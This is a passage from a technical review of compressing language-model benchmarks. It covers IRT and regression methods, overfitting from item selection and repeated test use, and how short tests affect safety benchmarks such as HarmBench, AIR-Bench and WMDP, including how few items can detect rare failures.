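A correlation of −0.2, however, accounts for only 4% of the variation in errors, so similarity would be a poor guide to the error on any one model. An evaluator could estimate a new model's similarity from its answers to a random subset. A low value would be a reason to distrust a regression, though a high value would be only limited reassurance.

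### Proposed remedies

#### Recalibrating with newer models

Hofmann et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. both recommend updating the calibration as models improve. The experiments partly support this. Extending the calibration range from the bottom 50% to the bottom 70% reduced the mRMR method's error from 10.5 points to 7.6, but the plain mean's error was still less than half that. Recalibration seems to work well only when it includes models about as strong as the target.

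For a developer's strongest model, that may mean running the model itself on the full benchmark, which leaves no score to estimate. The results would still be useful for estimating the scores of later checkpoints and cheaper versions of the same model. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* recommends its method for this kind of work, such as following a training run or comparing settings on models behind the frontier. Ling and colleagues similarly recommend reporting full-benchmark results for final evaluations where possible.

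#### Correcting a random sample with AIPW

AIPW is the only one of Zhang and colleagues' methods that beat the plain mean on stronger models. With 50 items, it had a lower error than the mean on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It still works on stronger models because it starts from a random sample and uses the calibration models only to correct for chance differences between that sample and the full benchmark.

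The benefit is small, though. AIPW reduced the error by an average of 12.6% with 50 items and 2.3% with 200. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, an evaluator could get about the same improvement by adding 15 items to the 50, or 10 to the 200. Adding items, unlike using AIPW, doesn't require any calibration model to answer the full benchmark. In the experiment with 30 calibration models, the confidence intervals of AIPW and the plain mean overlapped. AIPW is worth using when suitable calibration data already exist, but it does little to reduce the number of items a frontier model must answer.

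#### Choosing items by content

If weak models' answers are misleading, an evaluator could ignore them and choose items by what they ask. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, propose a method that works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4o to rate every item from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences.
2. Group items with similar ratings, and give the target model one item from each group.
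3. Fit a curve for each kind of demand, relating the target's right and wrong answers to the ratings. Average the 16 curves to predict the target's chance of passing each unseen item.
4. Blend these predictions with a mean of the target's answers, weighted by group size.

The method builds its curves from the target model's own answers, so the limits of weaker models cannot affect it the way they affect a regression. It does depend on how well GPT-4o can judge what a difficult item requires.

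Bean and colleagues tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, for which they could find no public table of item-level results. They ran six models in full, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and drew ten subsets of each size. The table gives the mean absolute error and its standard error.

| Share of items | Random items, plain mean | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.6 ± 0.3 | 5.6 ± 0.6 |
| 1% | 5.3 ± 0.5 | 3.5 ± 0.3 |
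| 2% | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 2.9 ± 0.3 |

Scales++ has a clear advantage with 1% of the questions. With 2%, or about 50 questions, the difference is well within the noise. The standard errors describe variation between subsets, so they don't measure how well the method would work on models other than these six. The errors for random subsets are about what sampling theory predicts for models that score around 10%. If the six models did score that low, an error of 2.9 points would be more than a quarter of their score.

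A larger test used the 95 newest of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard as targets. With about 70 items in total, the error was 3.2 points for Scales++, 3.5 for gp-IRT and 4.2 for random sampling. With about 290 items, Scales++ and random sampling were nearly equal, at 1.9 and 2.1 points, and gp-IRT had an error of 2.7. The error of p-IRT rose from 6.2 points to 7.7 as the subset grew, another sign that adding items does not correct an IRT model that fits its targets badly.

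Scales++ seems to help with very small subsets, and its accuracy does not fall sharply on new models, but its advantage over random sampling soon disappears as the subsets grow. Results on the six individual benchmarks were mixed. Bean and colleagues also warn that the ratings may be less useful when all the items come from one field, as they often do in a test of biological or cyber capabilities. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, only 52% of the items had a unique set of ratings. The poor results of the wording-based methods in Ling and colleagues' tests show that choosing items by content is not reliable in general, although they don't apply directly to Scales++, which rates what items demand.

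### Items that no calibration model has solved

When every calibration model fails an item, the item's difficulty has no finite best estimate, because in the two-parameter IRT model, raising the difficulty parameter b always makes that result more probable.

| Difficulty b | Chance that all 100 models fail | Chance that a new model at θ = 4 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 98% |
| 3 | 78% | 88% |
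| 4 | 97% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 12% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 2% |

The calibration results fit a difficulty of 3 almost as well as a difficulty of 6. But a much stronger model would almost certainly succeed if the difficulty were 3 and almost certainly fail if it were 6.

IRT software still returns a difficulty estimate for unsolved items, because it usually combines the data with a prior distribution for difficulty. For these items, the estimate comes largely from the prior. If the estimate is too low, p-IRT will predict that a strong model passes many unseen items it would fail, and if it is too high, p-IRT will predict failures on items the model could pass.

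Now suppose a new model is the first to solve one of these items. How much this changes its estimated score depends on the method:

- Ridge regression gives the item zero weight, because the item was the same for every calibration model. The pass changes nothing.
- Kernel ridge regression measures similarity by counting the items that both models passed. No calibration model passed this one, so the pass again changes nothing.
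- K-means clustering on calibration answers puts all the unsolved items in one group, since each has the same list of zeros. If they make up 10% of the benchmark, a single answer moves the weighted mean by ten points.
- The plain mean counts the pass like any other.
- AIPW also counts it, and because its predictor is fitted to the target's own answers, the pass raises the predictions for the other unsolved items.

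Compressed subsets often contain no items that every calibration model failed to solve. Metabench removes items on which the calibration models hardly differ, and mRMR's selection criterion gives no reason to include them. A new model could therefore solve problems that no earlier model had solved, and its score on the subset would not change.

Unsolved items should be rare on multiple-choice tests. If 30 models guess independently among four options, the chance that they all miss a given item is about 0.02%. Unsolved items are more likely in open-ended questions and agent tasks, where guessing rarely works.

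An evaluator can test a stronger model on a separate random sample of the items that no calibration model solved, and report that result separately. If 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are unsolved and the new model passes 5 of a random 50 of them, its estimated pass rate on the unsolved items is 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4% to 21%. Those passes add only about two points to the estimated full score, but they are direct evidence that the model can do something no calibration model could.

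## Overfitting through item selection and repeated use

Overfitting can make a compressed subset misleading even for a model no stronger than the calibration models. Some items may have looked informative by chance, because the evaluator had only a few models to judge them by. Developers may also learn which items are in the subset, then select or train models that do well on those items but no better on the rest of the benchmark. The errors in the last two sections already include the effect of chance selection, because they come from tests on held-out models, for which items that looked informative by luck are less useful. They don't include the effect of tuning to the subset, since nobody built those models with it in mind.

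### Items that look informative by chance

Suppose an item has nothing to do with ability, and every model has a 50% chance of passing it. Five calibration models can produce 32 patterns of answers. In four of these patterns, all the models above some level of ability pass and all those below it fail, so the item seems to separate strong models from weak ones perfectly. In a pool of 1,000 such items, about 125 would look perfect with five calibration models, about nine with ten, and almost certainly none with 20.

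IRT makes this problem worse. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains, when an item perfectly separates higher-ability models from lower-ability ones, a steeper curve always fits better, so the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit. A method that selects for high discrimination or Fisher information will choose that item first.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect on safety benchmarks with a split-half check:

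1. Divide the calibration models at random into two halves.
2. Fit a two-parameter IRT model to each half separately.
3. Take the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first fit.
4. Calculate how much of that discrimination the same items keep in the second fit.

The table gives the averages over ten random splits for two benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests.

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept, no priors | Discrimination kept, with priors |
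|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Selection alone can cause a large drop in estimated discrimination when items are tested on new models. If 500 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 25 items with the highest estimates will average about 1.8. In a second group of models, the same items will average about 1, or 55% of the first figure. If the 25 items were chosen from 5,000, the second average would be only about 46% of the first, because a larger pool contains more extreme errors.

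The priors in the last column make extreme discriminations and intercepts (another way of expressing an item's difficulty) less plausible from the start, but leave most estimates almost unchanged. Part of the improvement may be automatic, since lowering the highest estimates raises the share that survives even if the method selects the same 25 items. The check is therefore stronger evidence that priors make the estimates more realistic than that they lead to better items.

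Even an item that kept 68% of its estimated discrimination would supply only about 46% of the expected Fisher information (the square of 68%) for a model whose ability is near the item's difficulty. Without priors, it would supply about 8%. If an adaptive test stopped at a reported standard error of 0.3, and its items kept 68% of their discrimination, the standard error should have been reported as about 0.44. Fitting to all the models, instead of half of them as here, should reduce these errors somewhat.

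Specialists in human testing recognised this problem long ago. In *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, van der Linden and Glas point out that adaptive tests, like all methods that select a best subset of variables, tend to exploit estimation errors. They propose cross-validation as a check, which is also the idea behind splitting the models in half.

#### Whether a method chooses the same items again

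Another sign of chance selection is that a method chooses different items when the calibration models change. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* compared the stability of methods' selections across five random seeds, each with its own draw of calibration models. Its stability measure is 1 if a method always selects the same items and averages 0 if it selects at random. For example, two random subsets of 100 items from a 1,000-item benchmark would share about 10 items. If a method's two subsets share 40, its stability is (40 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.33.

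mRMR was more stable than all the competitive alternatives. Anchor points were unstable: on ARC Challenge, different draws of calibration models produced very different subsets, and the estimates fell into two distinct groups as a result.

Stability is only indirect evidence of quality. A method that always took the first 100 items would be perfectly stable, and random sampling has no stability but can't overfit through item selection. Even mRMR's estimates fit the calibration models too well. Their root mean square error was 0.6 points for those models on ARC Challenge, but averaged 1.9 points for held-out models over seven benchmarks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but an evaluator clearly shouldn't use the first to predict the second.

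Benchmark designers can also select on noise by keeping only the items that a current model fails. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 gives the example of a model that fails 30% of the items, which then become the new benchmark. That model scores 0% on the new benchmark by construction, but a new model that was no better would score 70% if the models' errors were independent. As shash42 acknowledges, errors are not independent in practice, and the remaining items may really be harder. But even a little luck in the selection will make later progress look faster than it is.

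The same model may also score above 0% when rerun on only the items it failed. Suppose it always fails 25% of the original items, passes another 10% half the time and always passes the rest. One run would leave a subset with 30% of the items, a sixth of which it failed by chance. On a second run it would pass about half of that sixth and score about 8%.

### Choosing a checkpoint on a subset

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on the same 100 items and keeps the one with the highest score, and that all 20 would score exactly 70% on the full benchmark. Each subset score has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87. If the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 79%, which is about 1.87 × 4.6 = 8.6 points too high.

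In practice the checkpoints answer the same items, and the error they share does not help one beat another. Under the error model in the section on sampling theory, the expected overstatement is

1.87 × (standard error) × √(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two checkpoints' marks. The table gives the overstatement in percentage points for 100 items and a true score of 70%.

| Checkpoints compared | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
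|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 8.1 | 3.6 |

Checkpoints from one training run are probably closer to the last column, although randomness in their answers lowers the correlation. Using 25 random items instead of 100 doubles the overstatement, to 5.4 points for 20 checkpoints at ρ = 0.9. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose checking many training stages with short tests, which is the kind of repeated use that creates this bias.

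The error's effect on safety depends on what the test measures. If developers keep the checkpoint with the best refusal score, they will overestimate its safety. If they keep the one with the highest score on a test of dangerous capabilities, they will overestimate those capabilities, which errs on the side of caution. But if a developer ran 20 equivalent versions and reported only the lowest score, the report would understate the capability by as much as 8.6 points.

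The developer can avoid selection bias by running the chosen checkpoint on a new random subset. The choice did not depend on those items, so the plain mean is again an unbiased estimate.

Training on the subset can distort scores much more. If a model memorises the answers to ten items it would otherwise have failed, its score rises by ten percentage points on a 100-item subset but by only 0.07 on a full benchmark of 14,000 items. The error can be even larger for a cluster-weighted mean if the memorised items represent large clusters.

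### The theory of reused test sets

Developers can overfit to a test without seeing a single question, as long as they learn their score after every attempt. Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits k sheets of random answers. The developer reverses every sheet that scores below 50%, then combines all the sheets by majority vote. Each sheet is now slightly better than chance on this particular test, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The expected score is roughly

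Φ(0.8 √(k/n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 100 sheets, the combined answers would score about 79% on a test of 100 questions but only 53% on a test of 14,000. On new questions they would score 50%.

Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015), along with a defence for competition leaderboards. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so developers don't see small lucky gains. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a more general method, the *reusable holdout*. For each result an analyst checks, it compares the value on the training data with the value on a secret test set. It returns the training value if the two are close, and otherwise returns the test value with random noise added.

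Both defences require the evaluator to keep the test secret and control the feedback. If a subset is published, developers can score their own answers as often as they like. Even if it is kept secret, the formal guarantees are too weak to be useful when the subset is very small. The Ladder's error bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of items, apart from a logarithmic factor and a constant. For 100 items, the cube-root term alone is more than 20 percentage points, although the actual error may be far smaller.

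Evidence also suggests that ordinary reuse does less harm than the worst case. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image recognition models agree on ImageNet much more often than their accuracy alone would imply, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting. The table of checkpoints shows the same effect, with a correlation of 0.9 removing about two thirds of the overstatement.

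But ImageNet's test set is very large, with 50,000 images. If the models were equally similar, chance could inflate the top score about 22 times as much on a subset of 100 items. Similarity between models also does not protect against a developer who trains on the items.

### Evidence of selective reporting and specialisation

Selective reporting happens on public leaderboards. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers rather than by scores on a fixed set of items, but picking the best of several variants inflates its score in a similar way. The best of 27 equally good variants with independent errors would on average appear about two standard errors better than it is.

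A developer can also specialise without memorising any item, by training only for the kinds of task on the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer in *Strategic Evaluation*. They prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that omits some society cares about, no scoring rule can guarantee that the developer will build the best model for society. If the evaluator instead draws the tasks at random after the model is finished, a developer who doesn't know which tasks to expect has a reason to train broadly.

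That incentive weakens as the evaluator repeats the test and the developer learns which tasks tend to come up. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting loss to society, which is proportional to

m / (m + F)

where m is the number of tasks the developer has observed and F is the number of tasks that matter. They assume that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what society values. For F = 1,000, ten rounds of ten tasks bring the limit to 9% of its maximum, and ten rounds of 100 tasks bring it to 50%. Smaller draws reveal less, but their scores are noisier. In the model, the evaluator can restore the incentive only by continually adding tasks that the earlier tests missed.

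A task in this model can be a single question, so the argument also applies to a compressed subset. If a developer is rewarded only for its score on 100 published items, it gains nothing from improving on the other 13,900. The result is theoretical, supported by a partly synthetic experiment on MMLU-Pro, and does not show how much developers specialise in practice.

None of these studies tests a compressed subset directly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on benchmark compression. The main challenges it identifies are generalisation to newer models and adoption by other researchers, not deliberate training against a known subset. It recommends refreshing subsets periodically when their coverage or ability to distinguish between models declines, which would also help against overfitting. It also suggests that the creators of new benchmarks publish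 a compact set of items from the start. That would save computation, but developers would have fewer items to memorise, and evaluators would have no larger pool to draw replacements from.

A developer could use existing checkpoints to measure selection bias, though not the effect of training on the items. It would select the checkpoint that scores best on a subset, run all the checkpoints on the full benchmark, and compare the subset's error for that checkpoint with its average error for the others.

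### How human adaptive tests protect their items

Exam providers have long had to deal with candidates who remember questions and pass them on. An item's *exposure rate* is the share of test-takers who receive it, and *test overlap* is the share of items that two test-takers have in common. An adaptive test that always chooses the most informative item will use a few popular items far too often, so providers use several kinds of *exposure control*:

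- *Random choice among good items.* The test picks at random from, say, the five most informative items.
- *Exposure limits.* The test sometimes passes over a popular item, with a probability set so that no more than a certain share of candidates will see it.
- *Stratification by discrimination.* The test uses less discriminating items at the start, when the ability estimate is still rough, and saves the sharpest ones for later.
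- *Large banks and rotation.* The provider keeps many more items than one test needs, changes which ones are in use, and retires those that have become too familiar.

Stratification may also reduce chance selection, because the test does not always select the items with the highest estimated discrimination. *a-Stratified Computerized Adaptive Testing in the Presence of Calibration Error* notes that the method balances item pool use while still estimating ability accurately. It also warns that earlier comparisons had treated the estimated item parameters as the true values.

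*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* applied the first of these measures to language models. After the opening item, its test chose at random from the five most informative items. Average exposure stayed below 12% in the main experiments, and two models shared between 13% and 24% of their items, whereas both figures are 100% with a static subset.

The protection depends on the size of the item bank. On MMLU's professional law questions, with 518 items and a loose stopping rule, each model answered about ten. Average exposure was 2.7% and overlap was 13%. Most of the overlap came from the first item, which was the same for every model. On college chemistry, with 77 items and a strict stopping rule, every model received every item.

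Exposing only a few items per test is also less reassuring for AI models than for people. A human candidate remembers a few items, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record all of them, and it may submit many versions of the model. If each of 50 checkpoints answers 30 items drawn at random from a bank of 1,000, the developer will have seen about 78% of the bank.

A static published subset uses none of the four measures. Every developer can see every item, and the evaluator cannot replace an item without changing the test. In return, the evaluator can compare any two models on identical items. An evaluator who periodically changes a private subset could still make such comparisons by running both models on each new version. A full benchmark of 14,000 items can supply 140 separate subsets of 100, but rotation protects these subsets only if the full benchmark is also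 private.

Random subsets are the easiest to rotate, because each new draw is as good as the last. A method that selects the most informative items uses up the best ones first. If the method is as stable as mRMR and the calibration results are public, a developer could run the same algorithm and predict many of the items in an unpublished subset.

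## Compressed safety benchmarks

Most of the evidence on compressed benchmarks so far comes from tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. On a safety benchmark, a model often passes an item by refusing a harmful request, and current models refuse nearly all the requests in some of these tests. Most items then do little to distinguish safer models from less safe ones, so careful selection could help more than it does on other benchmarks. Two research groups tested this in 2026 with item response theory.

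### Agreement with the full ranking

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues compressed six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Four consist of harmful or adversarial prompts: AIR-Bench 2024 (covering 314 risk categories), Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. The researchers took the results for these from HELM Safety, Stanford's collection of safety tests. They ran 29 models themselves on two multiple-choice tests, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so a wrong answer counts as safe.

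In each experiment, the researchers set aside ten models, calibrated on the rest, and measured how closely the subset's ranking of those ten matched the full benchmark's. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows the Spearman correlations at the subset size where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. The test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, where they stopped at about 3,000 items. At each step, the static method adds the item that most reduces the calibration models' standard errors.

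| Benchmark | Models | Items | Subset | Adaptive | Static | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

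Using six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items cuts the benchmark by 99.9%, but using 38 random items already cuts it by 99.3% and reaches 0.93. Most of the reduction requires no calibration, because a few items are enough to put ten models from a varied pool in rough order.

The order is also rough, since with ten models a coefficient of 0.90 allows one model to be three places too high and two other pairs of neighbours to be reversed. A coefficient of 0.90 from a single split would also be weak evidence, because its 95% interval with ten models runs from about 0.61 to 0.98. Averaging over many splits narrows this interval, but the splits reuse the same 29 to 82 models.

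Selecting items helps most clearly when nearly every model scores near the top. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models score above 95%. A model at 95.7% fails 43 of the 1,000 items, so a random sample of 51 items will include about two of its failures, and about one such sample in ten will include none. An adaptive test selects the items that other models failed, which works if the new model's failures are among them.

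On SafetyBench, selected items generally did worse than random ones. About 556 random items were enough for a correlation of 0.90, but 3,000 selected items were not. The IRT ability estimate doesn't seem to be the cause, because it reached 0.97 with random items. A version of the static method that draws equally from four bands of difficulty reached 0.91, which suggests that the unconstrained methods had concentrated on an unrepresentative part of the benchmark. With ten models held out, only 19 were left to estimate two parameters for each of 11,435 items, so some of the items that seemed to separate models best probably did so by chance. Selection did help in very small subsets. With 19 items, it gave a correlation of about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random sampling.

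WMDP is the only one of the six benchmarks that tests dangerous knowledge, and it also relies on 19 calibration models. With 78 items, the adaptive test had a small advantage over random item selection, and the static subset had none. Compression also saves little money. Running all 29 models on both multiple-choice tests cost about $100, or roughly $3.45 per model for 12,708 questions, so an evaluator might as well run WMDP in full.

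### Three factors and three short tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks. They fitted a separate IRT model to each benchmark, which gave each AI model eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every item, to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

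| Factor | Benchmarks | How the researchers marked responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searching for set phrases |

The last column shows that the factors divide the benchmarks exactly as the marking methods do, so differences in marking may partly explain why the factors are separate. The factor names therefore call for some caution. For instance, Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests but falls under truthfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the statistical pattern, not validated traits, and consider the evidence stronger for at least two factors than for exactly three.

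Scoring can also change the ranking a subset is supposed to reproduce. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined 715,312 evaluations of 26 small models and found that ambiguous results were common and that reasonable choices about how to count them shifted the models' rankings substantially. A subset that agrees closely with one of these rankings may agree much less with another.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a static 25-item test for each factor, using 75 items in total from a suite of more than 5,000. They calibrated on 75% of the models, tested on the other 25%, and repeated this 20 times. The errors below are root mean square errors in percentage points (the paper gives them as decimals, from 0.041 to 0.067).

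| 25-item test | Error, selected | Error, random | Spearman, selected | Spearman, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

These gains can be expressed as the number of random items needed to match each selected test. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, a random test would need about 44 items to match the refusal test, 34 to match the truthfulness test and 27 to match the contextual harm test. For contextual harm, careful selection therefore saves about two questions.

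Even the random subsets have smaller errors than sampling theory predicts for a plain mean, which has a standard error of 9.2 points for 25 items at a true score of 70%. The researchers used a regression fitted to the calibration models for both the selected and random subsets. This makes the comparison fair, but both sets of errors apply only to interpolation.

The adaptive tests' advantage over random subsets also shrank as the number of items grew. With about ten items, their errors on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard were 18% to 34% lower than those of random subsets. With 25 items, they were 4% to 21% lower, and with 50, random subsets were at least as accurate as the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. On a combined score for all eight, the advantage lasted to larger test sizes, and random subsets needed about 55 items to match the adaptive test's error with 25.

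The HarmBench result may not conflict with that of Spagliardi and colleagues, who found random choice just as good. They measured only rank agreement, and selection can reduce score errors while hardly changing the order. They also had fewer than half as many models and a different set of items (400, compared with 296). Together, the two studies suggest that selection can help when an evaluator can run only ten or twenty items, but that its advantage often disappears by 50 or 100.

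### Opposed traits in a single score

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Ability on it correlates at −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

An average over such benchmarks can hide large differences between models. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 55% of harmless ones, while another scores 75% on both measures. Both average 75%, so even a subset that estimated the average perfectly would not distinguish the first model, which refuses nearly half of harmless requests, from the second, which helps with a quarter of harmful ones.

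Training can produce the same trade-off within one model. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an eight-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 11.5% to 2–3%. But the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts written in the style of an attack rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. A test of harmful requests alone would show only the improvement. According to *PsychoSafe* (2026), SORRY-Bench's creators recommend pairing it with a test of over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on SORRY-Bench.

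A combined score is also harder to compress when its benchmarks reward opposed traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then used 25 adaptively chosen items to estimate how models ranked on that average. The estimated and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.79. This rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that higher scores meant stricter models on all three benchmarks. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation with 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any change of selection method produced.

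The reversed average is easier to estimate, but it measures strictness, so a model can score higher by refusing harmless requests. Developers should not simply maximise it. An evaluator who cares about both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones needs a separate score for each, with enough items to estimate both.

#### More than one trait within HarmBench

A single benchmark can measure several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 81 AI models to 398 HarmBench items. The items were 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests within a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them with several IRT models. The best IRT model with a single ability gave the true answers a geometric mean probability of 72%, compared with 77% for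 one with a separate ability for each kind of request.

Much of the difference seems to come from the copyright items. Without them, a second ability raised the figure only from 75% to 76%. Stewart and colleagues suggest that success on copyright items depends mostly on what text a model has memorised, which has little to do with whether it recognises a request as harmful.

Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT's assumptions look reasonable for these benchmarks because the model fits pass rates well, although they acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. They judge the fit on the same answers used to produce it, so the hidden-answer test is stronger evidence. The practical risk for a short test is an unbalanced selection of items. A random sample of 17 HarmBench items would include about four on copyright, but a method that assumes a single ability would not necessarily keep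 that proportion.

An unbalanced selection could also favour one developer. Stewart and colleagues found 13 items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models performed differently even when their overall refusal ability was the same. Only one such item remained when the researchers matched the models separately on each kind of request. The 13 items hardly affect a score based on 398 items, but a few of them could noticeably shift a score based on 17.

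### Refusal is different from capability

Almost all of these benchmarks measure how a model tends to respond rather than what it can do. Whether a model refuses questions about pathogens doesn't show how well it could answer them. A compressed refusal test could therefore reproduce the full test's score exactly without showing whether the model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold.

WMDP comes closer, but its multiple-choice questions test knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes its use in evaluating methods for removing hazardous knowledge from models, and cautions that a lower score does not prove that the capability is gone. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP among its public knowledge tests, alongside private tests of workflows that lead more directly to harmful biological agents. Neither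 compression study includes tests of such workflows.

The WMDP results also cover only how models rank. A developer can't tell from a rank agreement of 0.90 whether a model's true score is 60% or 70%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did estimate scores, but for refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm. If the errors of their refusal test are roughly normally distributed, about one model in 20 would be off by more than nine points. That is a wide margin given that Spagliardi and colleagues found 19 models scoring between 95% and 100% on HarmBench, although errors may be smaller near the top of the scale.

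### Items that every model passes

Both groups discarded items on which the models did not differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed these and unanswered items, which reduced their suite from 5,255 items to 5,067. Before choosing static subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues dropped items whose answers had a variance of 0.01 or less. With 77 models, a single dissenting answer gives a variance of 0.013, so this threshold removes only unanimous items.

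The selection methods then also avoid most items on which nearly all models get the same result. An item that a model has a 99% chance of passing provides about a twenty-fifth as much Fisher information as an equally discriminating item that the model has a 50% chance of passing.

Items that every model passes don't help rank those models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call such items useless in a forum post about their paper. But these items can reveal deterioration, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends regression tests with a pass rate of nearly 100%, on which any decline is a sign that something has broken. When agents begin to pass almost every task in a harder test, developers can run it continuously as a regression test.

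Models do start failing items they used to pass. In the adversarial training study above, the eight-billion-parameter model refused 4.5% of ordinary harmless prompts before the training and 32% to 36% afterwards. Safety can also deteriorate when nobody is trying to change it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that three open models gave substantially more harmful responses after fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions.

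Suppose a refusal benchmark has 1,000 items, and every calibration model passes the same 900. After fine-tuning, a model starts failing 90 of those 900 but performs as before on the other 100, so its full score falls by nine points. A subset drawn only from the 100 items that separate models would show no change. A random subset of 100 items would include about 90 of the 900 that every calibration model passes, and the fine-tuned model would fail about nine of them.

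An evaluator could keep the selected items for ranking and separately score a random sample of the items that every earlier model passed. This would require running more items, but the sample would need no item parameters or calibration beyond those earlier results.

### How rare a failure a short test can detect

For many safety questions, the average matters less than whether a serious failure ever occurs. If a model fails a share p of all prompts of some kind, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

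p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the *rule of three*, and medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. It works well for samples of more than about 30. If a model refuses 100 out of 100 harmful requests, its failure rate on similar requests could still be about 3%.

The table shows this limit for several test sizes and the chance that a model with a given true failure rate would still produce a clean result.

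| Items, no failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Chance of no failures at 1% | Chance of no failures at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 99% |
| 25 | 11% | 78% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 2% | 67% |
| 5,694 | 0.05% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

The last two rows use the sizes of HarmBench and AIR-Bench. Compressing AIR-Bench to 100 random items may preserve the ranking of models, but it makes the upper limit on the failure rate almost 60 times as high when no failures are observed. No estimation formula can recover the lost information from the answers alone, because the model was not tested on the other 5,594 prompts.

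Full benchmarks are also often too small to detect rare failures reliably. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5% when the true failure rate is 1%, and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 prompts. Kaur nevertheless argues that a clean result is valuable evidence about common failures, as long as developers publish the limit with it.

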